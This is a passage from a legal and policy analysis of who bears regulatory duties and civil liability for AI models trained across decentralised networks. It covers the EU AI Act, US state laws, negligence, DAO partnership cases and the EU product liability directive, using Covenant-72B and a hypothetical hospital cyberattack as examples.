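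The federal government has acted through the companies. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and had a great deal to lose by disobeying. If thousands of people had held copies of the weights, the same order to one company would not have taken the models out of use.

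The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also depends on companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. A network without a coordinator has no one who could sign the accord on its behalf and no staff to form a safety team.

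### The same training run under each law

Covenant-72B is a good test case because the facts about it are fairly well known. The second and third columns below describe a hypothetical run of the same kind that uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 42 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used.

| | Covenant-72B as it was | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, named coordinator | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, no coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covenant AI probably owes a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, plus the other ordinary duties if its release doesn't count as open-source | The coordinator owes everything in the systemic-risk column, unless it persuades the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced | The same duties exist, but nobody clearly has to perform them |
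| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| White House Accord | Nothing, as Covenant AI is not among the six companies | Nothing unless the coordinator signs | Nobody could sign |

Covenant AI is reasonably clearly responsible for the model under EU law, because it chose the data, ran the project and published the model under its own name. It could perhaps argue that the release was not a commercial activity, but that would be difficult because its network paid people in a tradable token. However, the EU would not require it to test the model for dangerous abilities.

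At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a named coordinator would have to do most of the safety work missing from the real run. Security would be especially difficult because every contributor in Covenant AI's design receives a full copy of the model's weights during training, and the European Commission treats the theft of weights as a serious incident. A plan to publish the weights would justify leaving them unguarded only once tests had shown that publication is safe. To protect them until then, the coordinator might have to approve contributors or split the model between them.

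The guidelines treat the first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market. Covenant AI published intermediate versions while training continued, and if its successor did the same, the coordinator's duties could also apply months before the model was finished.

With no coordinator, several parties meet part of the EU's definition:

| Candidate | Did they develop the model, or have it developed? | Did they place it on the EU market? |
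|---|---|---|
| A contributor | In part | No |
| The author of the protocol | Arguably, by getting others to train it | Not unless they also publish it |
| The person who uploads the finished model | Not necessarily | Yes, if the upload is commercial |
| A company that builds a product on it | No | Yes, as part of the product |
| The network as a whole | Yes | Perhaps, but it may not be a "body" in the legal sense |

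The protocol's author seems the most promising candidate for provider. A person who designs a training system, pays strangers to run it and publishes the result has surely had a model developed. The case is weaker if the author never publishes the model, or if the network starts training new models years after the author has left. Treating the whole network as the provider would fit the facts better, since "other body" is a broad phrase. But the AI Office would still need a contact address and someone with the power to carry out its orders.

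Under the rule about excluding Europe, if the network's founders forbade all use in the EU, the first company to build the model into a product there would become its provider and take on all of a provider's duties. If the founders set no such limit, the guidelines assign those duties to the upstream developer, and this model may not have one. The EU would therefore have a clearer responsible party if the founders tried to avoid the Act by excluding Europe than if they allowed use there.

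None of the three runs comes near the American thresholds. A run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed them, and California would then require a coordinator with a small income to report incidents and provide basic information about the model. If there were no coordinator, only the person who started the training could plausibly have any duties. Contributors would have none unless one of them supplied at least half of the computing power.

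### A missing rule or a missing person

An anonymous coordinator would pose a different problem from having no coordinator at all. If someone organises a training run under a false name, publishes the model in Europe and disappears, the AI Act applies to them just as it applies to Google, and they are breaking the law if they ignore their duties. The AI Office's remaining problem would be finding them, and the payment records, storage accounts and contributor lists that real runs leave behind could help.

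The EU may also be unable to collect a fine from a known coordinator in a country that won't cooperate, even though the law holds the right party responsible. Fixing either case requires investigators, cooperation between governments, or pressure on companies that deal with the coordinator. Rewriting the definition of a provider would achieve little.

If a model truly had no coordinator, investigators might identify every contributor and still find nobody who had both developed the model and placed it on the market. Lawmakers would then have to amend the Act to specify who carries the duties. This is hypothetical so far, because each large training run has had organisers whom the existing definition could plausibly cover. Europe's present difficulties are therefore mostly about enforcement.

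The European Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if it turns out to be dangerous. The Commission says the extra duties begin when the provider "is informed of the designation decision", so they would never begin if there were no provider to inform.

Some rules avoid the difficulty by applying to users as well as developers. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's amended AI Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers professional users who set out to make such images, so it could apply to them even if nobody could identify the model's developer. But the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use, so other laws would have to deal with people who make such images at home. A ban on particular uses also can't make anyone test a model before its release.

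### Regulating companies instead of models

Some critics think lawmakers should stop using the properties of models to decide whom to regulate. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed regulating the large companies that develop the most advanced systems. Their sample wording covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

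They mainly argue that the computing power used in training is becoming a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was far smaller than the leading models but beat many of them at mathematics and programming because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. A threshold based on training compute would probably have missed it. Officials would also have to decide whether to count failed runs, artificial training text and learning after release, and companies could exploit the rules they set.

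Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some risks don't come from any single model. A company may let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or hire an employee who sabotages its safety systems. Rules for the whole company can cover its security and management, and regulators don't have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. These are good reasons to regulate OpenAI or Google as whole companies.

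The proposal would do very little about shared training runs. Suppose an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 14 million chip-hours and cost $28 million, less than 3% of the trigger. A coordinator whose only activity was this run would be exempt, even though the AI Act would presume that its model posed systemic risk.

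A training run costing $1 billion might also escape regulation if thousands of contributors paid for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected companies to try splitting their spending between subsidiaries, and noted that courts and regulators have ways to deal with this. Banking regulators, for example, can treat several firms as one if the same people control them. These methods would expose a company posing as a network of independent contributors, but would find no common owner if the contributors really were independent.

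The two authors also discussed a version in which training a single model with 10²⁶ FLOP would subject a developer's whole business to the rules. This version could cover a coordinator with a small budget whose contributors supplied the chips. But it would still apply only to developers, and a network without one has no board, security staff or chief risk officer for the rules to govern.

Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their proposal for the most advanced companies and concede that it may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They write that they have no "very good answer" for that situation. They think government restrictions on who may possess or use powerful models would seriously threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation. They are more confident about protecting power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure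 against attacks that use AI, which governments can do without knowing who made the model.

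## Could courts hold the contributors or organisers liable?

Courts could probably hold the organisers of a shared training run liable if they were careless about a danger they could foresee. Ordinary contributors have good defences against a claim of carelessness because they decide so little. Partnership law is a bigger threat to them, since people who run a business together can each be liable for all of its debts, even if they did nothing wrong. No court appears to have decided a case about a shared training run. The nearest precedents concern cryptocurrency networks, and in several of them the court decided only whether the claim could go ahead.

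Suppose 70 contributors train a model far more capable than any real shared run has produced, and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient suffers lasting injuries as a result. The criminal is liable, but nobody can find them, so the patient's lawyers turn to the people who made the model.

### Negligence

Under California law, a person who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California considered duty and breach in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a case about a cryptocurrency lending platform. A hacker had tricked one of the platform's programmers into opening an infected document and stolen about $55 million. Nineteen users, who had lost $1.7 million between them, sued the platform's founders and investors.

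People generally owe others a duty to take care not to harm them, but someone who has lost only money must usually also show a "special relationship" with the defendant. To decide whether one exists, courts ask, among other things, whether the defendant's dealings were meant to affect the plaintiff and how foreseeable the harm was. The bZx users passed this test easily because they had deposited money on the platform, hackers had robbed it three times before, and its creators had told users not to worry about theft. Our injured patient could rely on the general duty, although courts hesitate to hold one person liable for another's crime. The hospital would find it harder to recover lost income because it never dealt with the network.

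Breach means falling short of reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Filtering dangerous biology out of Covenant-72B's training text would have taken about 280 chip-hours, which cost around $560 at $2 an hour. If the filter prevented even a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $1,000, and Hand's formula would call it careless to skip the filter. Staff time would add to the cost, and Covenant-72B was probably too weak for the filter to prevent much. But the organisers of a much stronger model would struggle to explain why they had saved so little money at such a risk.

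A contributor can't filter the text or change the settings. Almost the only precautions they can take are to read what the organisers have published and to stay away if the project looks dangerous. A contributor who joined after the model had publicly failed a test for weapons knowledge would be much easier to blame than one who joined before anyone had tested it.

Causation is even harder to prove. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. Covenant-72B usually had more contributors than the validator accepted, so nearly all of them could argue that somebody else would have taken their place. California courts ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which lets them handle cases where several causes would each have been enough to produce it. A company that contributed to every round might meet that test, but somebody who joined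 for an afternoon surely wouldn't.

The patient must also prove that the criminal used this model and that it made a difference. Any defendant, including an organiser, could reply that the criminal would otherwise have downloaded a different one. This reply is strong for the shared runs so far, because companies give away better models. It would be much weaker if the shared model were the best one available.

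A stranger's deliberate crime can break the chain of causation, but generally not when the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Organisers who skipped a test of the model's hacking ability could hardly argue that its use for hacking was unforeseeable.

Damage is the easiest element to prove in this example. It would be a serious obstacle for people who only fear what a model might do, because negligence law normally compensates harm that has already happened.

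### Two hunters and one pellet

Courts sometimes relax the rules on causation when a victim cannot prove which of several people caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man at about the same moment, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove who had shot him, so the California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his. Neither could, and both were held liable for the whole injury under what lawyers call alternative liability.

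Alternative liability fits an averaged model badly. The rule comes from a case in which two hunters fired carelessly and one pellet injured the plaintiff, and it holds each hunter liable unless he can show the pellet wasn't his. Every accepted update went into the model's weights, so no single contribution corresponds to that pellet. A patient harmed by the model needs evidence that any contributor was careless more than help working out which one was responsible.

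Although sabotage looks closer to the hunting case, *Summers* gives a court no good reason to shift the burden of proof onto an innocent contributor. Suppose someone planted a hidden fault in the model, and the records narrow the suspects to two contributors. Only one of them did anything wrong, and the other just happened to submit work in the same round, whereas both people in *Summers* had been careless.

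### Dividing the bill by computing power

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) went further. It concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Around 200 companies had made it, and Judith Sindell could not find out whose product her mother had taken. The California Supreme Court let her claim go ahead if she sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it could show that it had not made the doses her mother took. The court later held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that no company had to cover another's share.

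A shared training run could leave much better records than the drug trade did. Imagine that a public ledger lists every accepted update in a run of 1,000 rounds with 20 updates in each, so N = 20,000. If contributor i supplied nᵢ of them and the damage is D, then

payment by i = D × nᵢ / N

For damage of $10 million, the result might look like this:

| Contributor | Accepted updates | Share | Payment |
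|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company with five IDs | 5,000 | 25% | $2.5 million |
| A startup with two IDs | 2,000 | 10% | $1 million |
| A university laboratory | 500 | 2.5% | $250,000 |
| Owners nobody can identify | 12,500 | 62.5% | Nothing |

The patient would receive $3.75 million. A court might not allow even that, since 37.5% may not be a substantial share. *Sindell* set no minimum, but the plaintiff there said that six or seven companies had made about 90% of the drug. The ledger also lists IDs rather than owners, so somebody would have to discover that five of the IDs belonged to one company.

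A more serious problem is that a share of compute is a poor measure of fault. The DES makers sold essentially the same drug, so a company with 10% of the market had very roughly a 10% chance of having harmed any given patient. A training run has no equivalent probability, because every contributor helped make the one model the criminal used. A contributor's share shows how much they added to the model's general ability, but a saboteur might need very few updates to do great harm. If liability followed compute, a coordinator who chose the data but supplied no chips would owe nothing. Post-training would also count for little, although it largely determines what a model refuses to do.

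The best argument for dividing liability by compute anyway comes from *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), another DES case. New York's highest court held each company liable in proportion to the risk it had created for the public as a whole, even if it could prove that it hadn't supplied the plaintiff's mother. By that reasoning, contributors could pay for the risk they had helped to create. But each DES company had chosen to sell a dangerous drug, whereas most contributors make few decisions about the model. A jury dividing fault in the ordinary way would consider what each person knew and decided, and would probably assign most of the fault to the organisers.

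### Acting together

People who pursue a wrongful plan together, or who knowingly give it substantial help, can each be liable for all the resulting harm. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court held a burglar's partner liable for a killing he committed during a break-in. She had kept the books and handled the money for his trade in stolen goods, and the court inferred that she knew what he was doing.

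Training a language model is lawful, so contributors to an ordinary training run share no wrongful plan. They would if the organisers had advertised the model as a tool for hacking into hospitals. Anyone who lent chips to that project could expect to be held liable, as a burglar's bookkeeper was in Halberstam v. Welch (1983) for a killing he committed during a break-in.

*Hall v. du Pont* (1972) shows how companies in the same industry can be liable together without a plan to do wrong. Blasting caps with no warnings on them had injured 13 children in separate accidents. The children's families sued six manufacturers, almost the entire American industry, along with its trade association. They said the companies had followed common safety standards and left part of their safety work to the association. Judge Jack Weinstein refused to dismiss the claims, reasoning that companies which jointly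 controlled a risk might be jointly liable for it, a theory lawyers call enterprise liability.

Weinstein warned that enterprise liability might be unreasonable for "a decentralized industry composed of countless small producers". A permissionless run nearly fits that description, and the court in *Sindell* declined to apply the theory to some 200 drug makers. It suits a small group of organisers much better. The three people who approve changes to Bittensor's software share control in a way that its contributors do not, as would the members of a Project Tapestry working group that set the training rules.

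### How a network becomes a partnership

Partnership law can make people pay for harm they did not cause. In California, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership "whether or not the persons intend to form a partnership". They need no contract or registration. Each partner is normally liable for all the partnership's debts, so a victim can collect the whole sum from the richest partner, who must then try to recover the other partners' shares from them.

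Three cases have tested how this applies to decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. The people who hold a DAO's tokens, rather than conventional managers, vote on what it should do, and software carries out many of the decisions.

In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the successor of the bZx organisation for running an illegal trading platform. A court held in December 2022 that a DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, a group that acts together without forming a company. Nobody defended the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment against it. According to the CFTC (2023), the court found that the DAO was a "person" that could break commodities law, fined it $643,542 and banned it from trading. The judgment was against the DAO itself, but in a separate administrative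 order the agency found the founders liable as members for any debts arising from the DAO's violations.

In *Sarcuni*, the Southern District of California court refused in March 2023 to dismiss the claim that everyone who held the bZx voting token was a partner. Token holders could propose and vote on spending, including payments from the treasury to themselves. The defendants objected that this would expose every holder to unlimited personal liability. The judge rejected that objection because the founders could have registered a company with limited liability and had chosen not to. The judge dismissed the claims against two of the founders' companies because nobody had shown that they held tokens or helped to run the DAO. Goodwin's *Court Holds All DAO Governance Token Holders Can Be Held Responsible* (2023) explained that the theory would put each partner's personal assets at risk regardless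 of how much control they had.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest reasoning in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024). Lido pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards from the Ethereum network and keeps part of the proceeds. Andrew Samuels had lost money on about 132 Lido tokens and said that Lido should have registered them as securities. Dolphin, a company that appeared in Lido's defence, argued that Lido was only software and could not be sued. The judge disagreed because Lido had hired more than 70 employees, kept a treasury and made decisions by vote.

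Samuels had also sued four investment firms, three of which stayed in the case. Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development, Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in governance, and Dragonfly had used its tokens to vote to sell itself more tokens. The fourth, Robot Ventures, was dismissed because Samuels had alleged little more than that it bought tokens. The judge left open who belonged to the partnership, which might include only the founders or everyone who had ever voted.

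Samuels has not yet won the case. DL News stressed that at such an early stage he needed only to allege a partnership adequately. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the court ruled that the defence had lost any right to move the dispute to private arbitration by waiting too long to ask.

### Who in a training network resembles a partner?

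In *Sarcuni*, holding a voting token was enough to make someone a plausible partner, whereas the plaintiff's theory in *Samuels* covered only people with a real ability to take part in management. The difference matters to contributors because a network that pays them in voting tokens might make them partners with their first payment under the broader theory, but not under the narrower one.

| Role in a training network | Nearest equivalent in the cases | Could they be a partner? |
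|---|---|---|
| Founder who writes the rules and keeps a stake | The founders of bZx and Lido | Very likely, if the network is a business for profit |
| Fund that buys many tokens and helps to govern | Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz | Probably |
| Fund that only buys tokens | Robot Ventures | Only under the broader theory |
| Contributor who keeps voting tokens and uses them | An active bZx token holder | Possibly |
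| Contributor who takes payment for computing and has no vote | A supplier or contractor | Probably not |
| Volunteer in a project that seeks no profit | None | No |

Payment alone is weak evidence that a contributor is a partner. California presumes that anyone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, except when the share is paid as wages or as payment to an independent contractor. Most contributors look more like contractors, since they supply computing power and are paid for it. A vote on how to spend the treasury would make them look more like owners. Bittensor's new rule moves subnet owners in that direction by offering them ownership and voting rights in exchange for locking up their network tokens.

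If the organiser is an ordinary company, as Prime Intellect and Pluralis Research are, the victim would sue the company. Its shareholders could normally lose no more than they had invested. Partnership law matters most when the people in charge never set up a legal entity to run the network.

### What a Wyoming association would change

A network can avoid accidental partnership by choosing a legal form. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* noted in 2023 that Tennessee, Utah and Wyoming already had laws limiting liability for DAOs. In 2024 Wyoming added the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which needs at least 100 members who have agreed to pursue a common nonprofit purpose. It can run a business and pay members reasonably for their work, but it can't distribute profits to them as dividends.

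The association is a legal person separate from its members. It can own property, sign contracts and be sued, and members don't owe its debts merely because they belong to it. California's partnership statute also excludes associations formed under other kinds of statute, so a network that had properly adopted the Wyoming form would have a good answer to the argument in *Samuels*.

In the hospital example, the patient could sue the association by name instead of having to find 70 people. But the patient could collect only from the association's funds, unless particular members had been careless themselves. An organiser who ignored a frightening test result would still be personally liable for that, because the Wyoming form protects members only from the association's liabilities.

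The arrangement is fair only if the association has money or insurance to compensate victims. The legal form also might not suit every training run. Covenant-72B's organisers counted at least 70 participants, which may have been too few members to qualify, and contributors who want a share of the profits would need a different legal form.

### The people who write the code

A protocol's author might never vote, hold a token or supply a chip. Several cases about Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide its origin, show how courts treat such authors and their software.

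The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 after North Korean hackers used it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the parts of the code that nobody could change any longer. The sanctions law covers property, and the court reasoned that nobody can own something that nobody can control or keep others from using. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The ruling shows how a power that depends on ownership can fail when nobody controls its target, but it doesn't excuse programmers for harm done by code they wrote.

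Prosecutors had more success against an individual. In August 2025, a jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to operate an unlawful money transmitting business. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said the service had moved more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds. The jury could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The Block's *US prosecutors seek October 2026 retrial for Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm* (2026) reported that prosecutors asked in March 2026 to retry him on both charges. In late August, the judge postponed the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). She had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal.

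The same judge, Katherine Polk Failla, ruled for the creators of Uniswap, an exchange that runs on automated code, in a civil case. Investors had bought fraudulent tokens on the exchange and, unable to find the fraudsters, sued its creators. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses ‘Scam Token’ State Law Claims Against Creators* reports that she dismissed the claims on 2 March 2026. She wrote that building a place where fraud could happen "is not the same as affirmatively assisting in its perpetration", and found that the investors had not shown that the creators actually knew about the particular frauds, gave them substantial help or profited from them.

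This helps the creators of a training protocol, who could say that they built a general tool and strangers used it to make a harmful model. The argument would be weaker if they had also chosen that model's data, or had kept paying contributors after learning what the model could do. The investors also accused Uniswap's creators of helping with other people's fraud, a claim that requires knowledge of the fraud. A negligence claim against a protocol's creators would require only that they should have foreseen the danger.

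English courts have considered whether programmers owe a fiduciary duty, the strict loyalty that a trustee owes a beneficiary, to the people who rely on their software. In *Tulip Trading v. van der Laan*, a company linked to the computer scientist Craig Wright said that hackers had taken its access to bitcoin worth billions of dollars. It wanted the developers who maintained Bitcoin's software to restore that access by changing the code. The High Court dismissed the claim at an early stage in 2022, but the Court of Appeal revived it in February 2023, holding that there was a serious question to try about whether the developers controlled the software so completely that they owed bitcoin owners this duty. No court answered that question, because Tulip dropped the case in 2024 after another judge rejected Wright's long-standing claim to have invented Bitcoin.

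Even if Tulip had won, the patient in our example would gain little. Tulip said it had entrusted property to the developers, but the patient never used the model or relied on its makers. The remedy would not work for an open-weight model either. Bitcoin's developers could at least propose a change for everyone to install, but the model's contributors cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

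### Would liability punish the wrong people?

Programmers and investors worry that rulings like these will deter people from harmless activity. Qureshi's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable For Lido DAO's Actions* reports that a lawyer at Andreessen Horowitz complained that even posting in a forum might bring liability. Similar fears arose at a hearing in Storm's case, where a prosecutor seemed to suggest that people might be liable if their money had mixed with criminals' money. Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* quotes an industry advocate who complained that the government "still does not understand the tech at issue".

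The same worry applies to AI. A student who lends a graphics card to a training run is doing something similar to what Folding@home's volunteers did for medical research. If that student could lose their savings over a stranger's crime, sensible people would stay away, leaving only contributors with nothing to lose or a good way to hide. Researchers who publish training methods would also have reason to worry, even though anyone can use the same methods to train harmless models.

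Courts can answer much of this by looking at control, knowledge and profit. In *Samuels*, the court kept the firms that had plausibly taken part in running Lido as defendants and dismissed the one that had apparently only bought tokens. The Uniswap ruling depended partly on what the creators knew and what they gained. For Covenant-72B, all three factors point to the company that chose the data, changed the settings and published the result, while a contributor who supplied chips for a week would have little control or knowledge. A contributor's profit should count for little by itself, since any business that rents out computers also profits from doing so.

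An organiser may respond by giving up control, as bZx's founders tried to do. Before the handover, co-founder Kyle Kistner said on a public call that when regulators asked the platform to comply, it could do nothing "because we've given it all to the community". The *Sarcuni* ruling quoted the remark and treated it as a reason to recognise a partnership.

A founder who gives up control for honest reasons, years before anything goes wrong, deserves more sympathy, but a court can also consider whether the launch itself was negligent. Starting a training run that nobody will be able to stop, without first testing where it might lead, may be careless. For a model with no coordinator, this seems the most promising claim against an individual, and it does not require proof that the founder still controlled anything when the harm occurred.

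### Finding the defendants and getting paid

A plaintiff has to deliver a lawsuit to somebody before it can start. The CFTC gave notice to Ooki DAO through a web forum and a help bot on its website. The judge then told the agency to serve the two founders as well. CoinDesk's *bZeroX founders are no longer part of Ooki DAO lawyer says* (2022) reported that their lawyer said he could accept the papers for them as individuals but not for the DAO. He pointed out that their settlement with the agency required them to stop taking part in the DAO.

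In Lido's case, too, the court accepted public postings as proper notice, which left the DAO 14 days to respond or risk losing by default. *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, a proposal on Lido's forum, said the DAO had no mechanism for appointing anyone to speak for it in court. Token holders voted to give Dolphin up to 200,000 DAI, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, to ask for a dismissal. A training network with valuable tokens might pay for a defence in the same way, but there might be no money for one if the run had finished and its contributors had moved on.

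To sue contributors personally, a plaintiff must find out who they are. Payments on a public ledger help, because investigators can trace them to an exchange that has checked its customers' identities. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, another mixing service, without revealing his name. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. But identifying him took a criminal investigation, and he was one man running a service that had operated for about ten years. A private plaintiff would have to ask courts to order cloud companies and exchanges to hand over records, perhaps 70 times and in a dozen countries.

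Courts may be unable to hold people liable even when their names are known. Of Lido's three founders, one lives in Cyprus, another lives in a remote Australian territory, and the whereabouts of the third are apparently unknown. Tom Bean, a co-founder of bZx, got out of the *Sarcuni* case after arguing that the court had no jurisdiction over him, even though it had found that he might well be a partner. A plaintiff who wins at home may have to go to court again in the country where the defendant keeps their money, and courts there may not accept a default judgment.

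The last difficulty is collecting damages. The bZx organisation adopted a plan to compensate people who had lost money by gradually buying back "debt tokens" from them, but the plaintiffs calculated that full repayment would take thousands of years. A training network may hold most of its wealth in its own token, whose price would probably collapse on news of a large judgment. The Ooki judgment also ordered web hosts and domain-name companies to take the site down, and this was easier to enforce than the orders against the DAO itself. The Lido proposal said that such takedowns had succeeded. They help to stop further harm but do not compensate people who have already been harmed.

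## Who compensates victims if the maker cannot be found?

Under European Union rules for products released from 9 December 2026, a business that sells a product containing the model would usually have to compensate people the product injures. If someone downloaded the model for free and no business sold anything, the victim may get nothing unless their country has a compensation fund, and no country appears to have created one for AI. An American bill would let courts make a model's operator pay when its developer is out of reach, but Congress has not passed it.

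### Liability without carelessness

Unlike a negligence claim, strict product liability depends on the product rather than on how the defendant behaved. If a kettle explodes and burns someone, the manufacturer has to pay even if its factory took every reasonable precaution. The usual justification is that the manufacturer can spread the cost over all its customers and is best placed to make future kettles safer.

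The EU has had a law like this since 1985, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces that law and explicitly covers software. The recitals, in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), add that this includes AI systems, whether people download them or use them over the internet. Information, such as an e-book or source code, does not count as a product. Someone who published only a file of weights might argue that a list of numbers is information too, but a working assistant is plainly software.

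The victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings don't make an unsafe product safe. The organisers of Teutonic-I warn on its download page that it may produce harmful text, but a company that sold a product based on the model could not escape liability by repeating the warning.

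Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. A hospital that lost income after a cyberattack would have to rely on some other law.

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December, and some will be late. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Delay matters because people generally can't enforce an EU directive against a private company. The old law still applies to products released before the deadline, though a new assistant built on an old model would be a new product.

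### From the manufacturer to the shop

Under the directive, the victim can claim from a series of people, so somebody in the EU usually has to pay.

| Who | When they are liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whenever the product is defective. This includes anyone who has a product made or sells it under their own name |
| Manufacturer of a component | If the component made the product defective, and the product's manufacturer put it there or agreed to it |
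| Anyone who substantially modifies a product | If they did so outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied it or put it into service |
| Importer, or the manufacturer's authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider, which does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching goods | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and there is no importer or representative inside it |
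| Distributor | If the victim can't identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request |
| Online platform where consumers buy from traders | On the same terms as a distributor, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, was supplying the product |

The one-month rule gives distributors a reason to know where their products come from. If a patient writes to a shop on 1 February, the shop can avoid liability by naming its own supplier by 1 March, even if that supplier is outside the EU. The patient then has to pursue the supplier. A shop that got its software from an anonymous account would struggle to do this, because an online handle probably doesn't identify anyone.

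Some of these roles fit AI poorly. Fulfilment providers handle parcels, so they will rarely be involved with a model that people download. An importer is more plausible, since a European firm could bring a foreign company's assistant to the EU market.

When several parties are liable, the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them, as with partners in a business. None of them can use a contract to limit what they owe the victim.

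If no one can be held liable, or those who are liable have no money, a member state may pay victims from a compensation scheme, preferably without using public revenue, but it is not required to. A victim in one country could therefore receive full compensation while someone with the same injury in another country received nothing.

### Free models and the businesses that use them

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Contributing to such software or uploading it to an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market, unless the upload is part of a business. A volunteer who trains a model and gives it away should therefore not be liable under the directive.

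A network that pays contributors in a tradable token is harder to classify. Under the recitals to the European Union's directive, software is commercial if users pay for it or, in most cases, if they provide personal data in exchange. Users of an open-weight model may do neither, but the directive also covers products that a company gives away as part of its business. Covenant AI would struggle to argue that its release was not commercial, as it would under the AI Act.

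A court would also have to decide whether publishing weights is enough to make a model open-source. The recitals describe software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone can use, modify and redistribute. The organisers of Teutonic-I published the weights but could not have published all the training data and code, because contributors kept their own.

A business that builds free software into its own product is liable for defects in that software, even when the people who wrote it are not. This rule matters most when a model has no identifiable developer, because the victim doesn't have to find out who trained the model.

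### A patient and a medical assistant

Suppose a company in Lyon downloads a model of unknown origin, trains it further on medical text and sells it to patients as an assistant. A woman asks whether she can take two medicines together. The assistant wrongly says she can, and she suffers permanent kidney damage. Her care and lost income come to €400,000.

1. The company is the manufacturer, because it developed the assistant and sold it under its own name. The original model is a component that the company chose to include.
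2. She asks the court to order the company to disclose its evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. The company can only hand over records it has, however, and it has none from the original training.
3. If the technology makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she needs to show only that a defect was likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works inside. The court would also presume a defect if the company had broken a mandatory safety rule for medical software that protects patients from this kind of harm.
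4. The company might reply that nobody could have discovered the fault with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would fail if a routine test on drug combinations would have revealed it, and the company can't excuse itself by saying that somebody else trained the model.
5. If she wins, the company pays the €400,000. It has nobody to recover the money from, and the model's makers may owe nothing anyway if they gave it away outside a business.

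The company's best argument may be that its software worked and only the information was wrong. In *VI v Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. But a newspaper only carries advice that a columnist wrote, whereas the assistant's software produces the advice itself. Courts will probably treat the two differently, though none has yet ruled on the question under the new directive.

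Small changes to the facts would change who pays:

| Change | Who would compensate her |
|---|---|
| The company is in Singapore, and a Spanish firm imports the assistant | The company or the importer |
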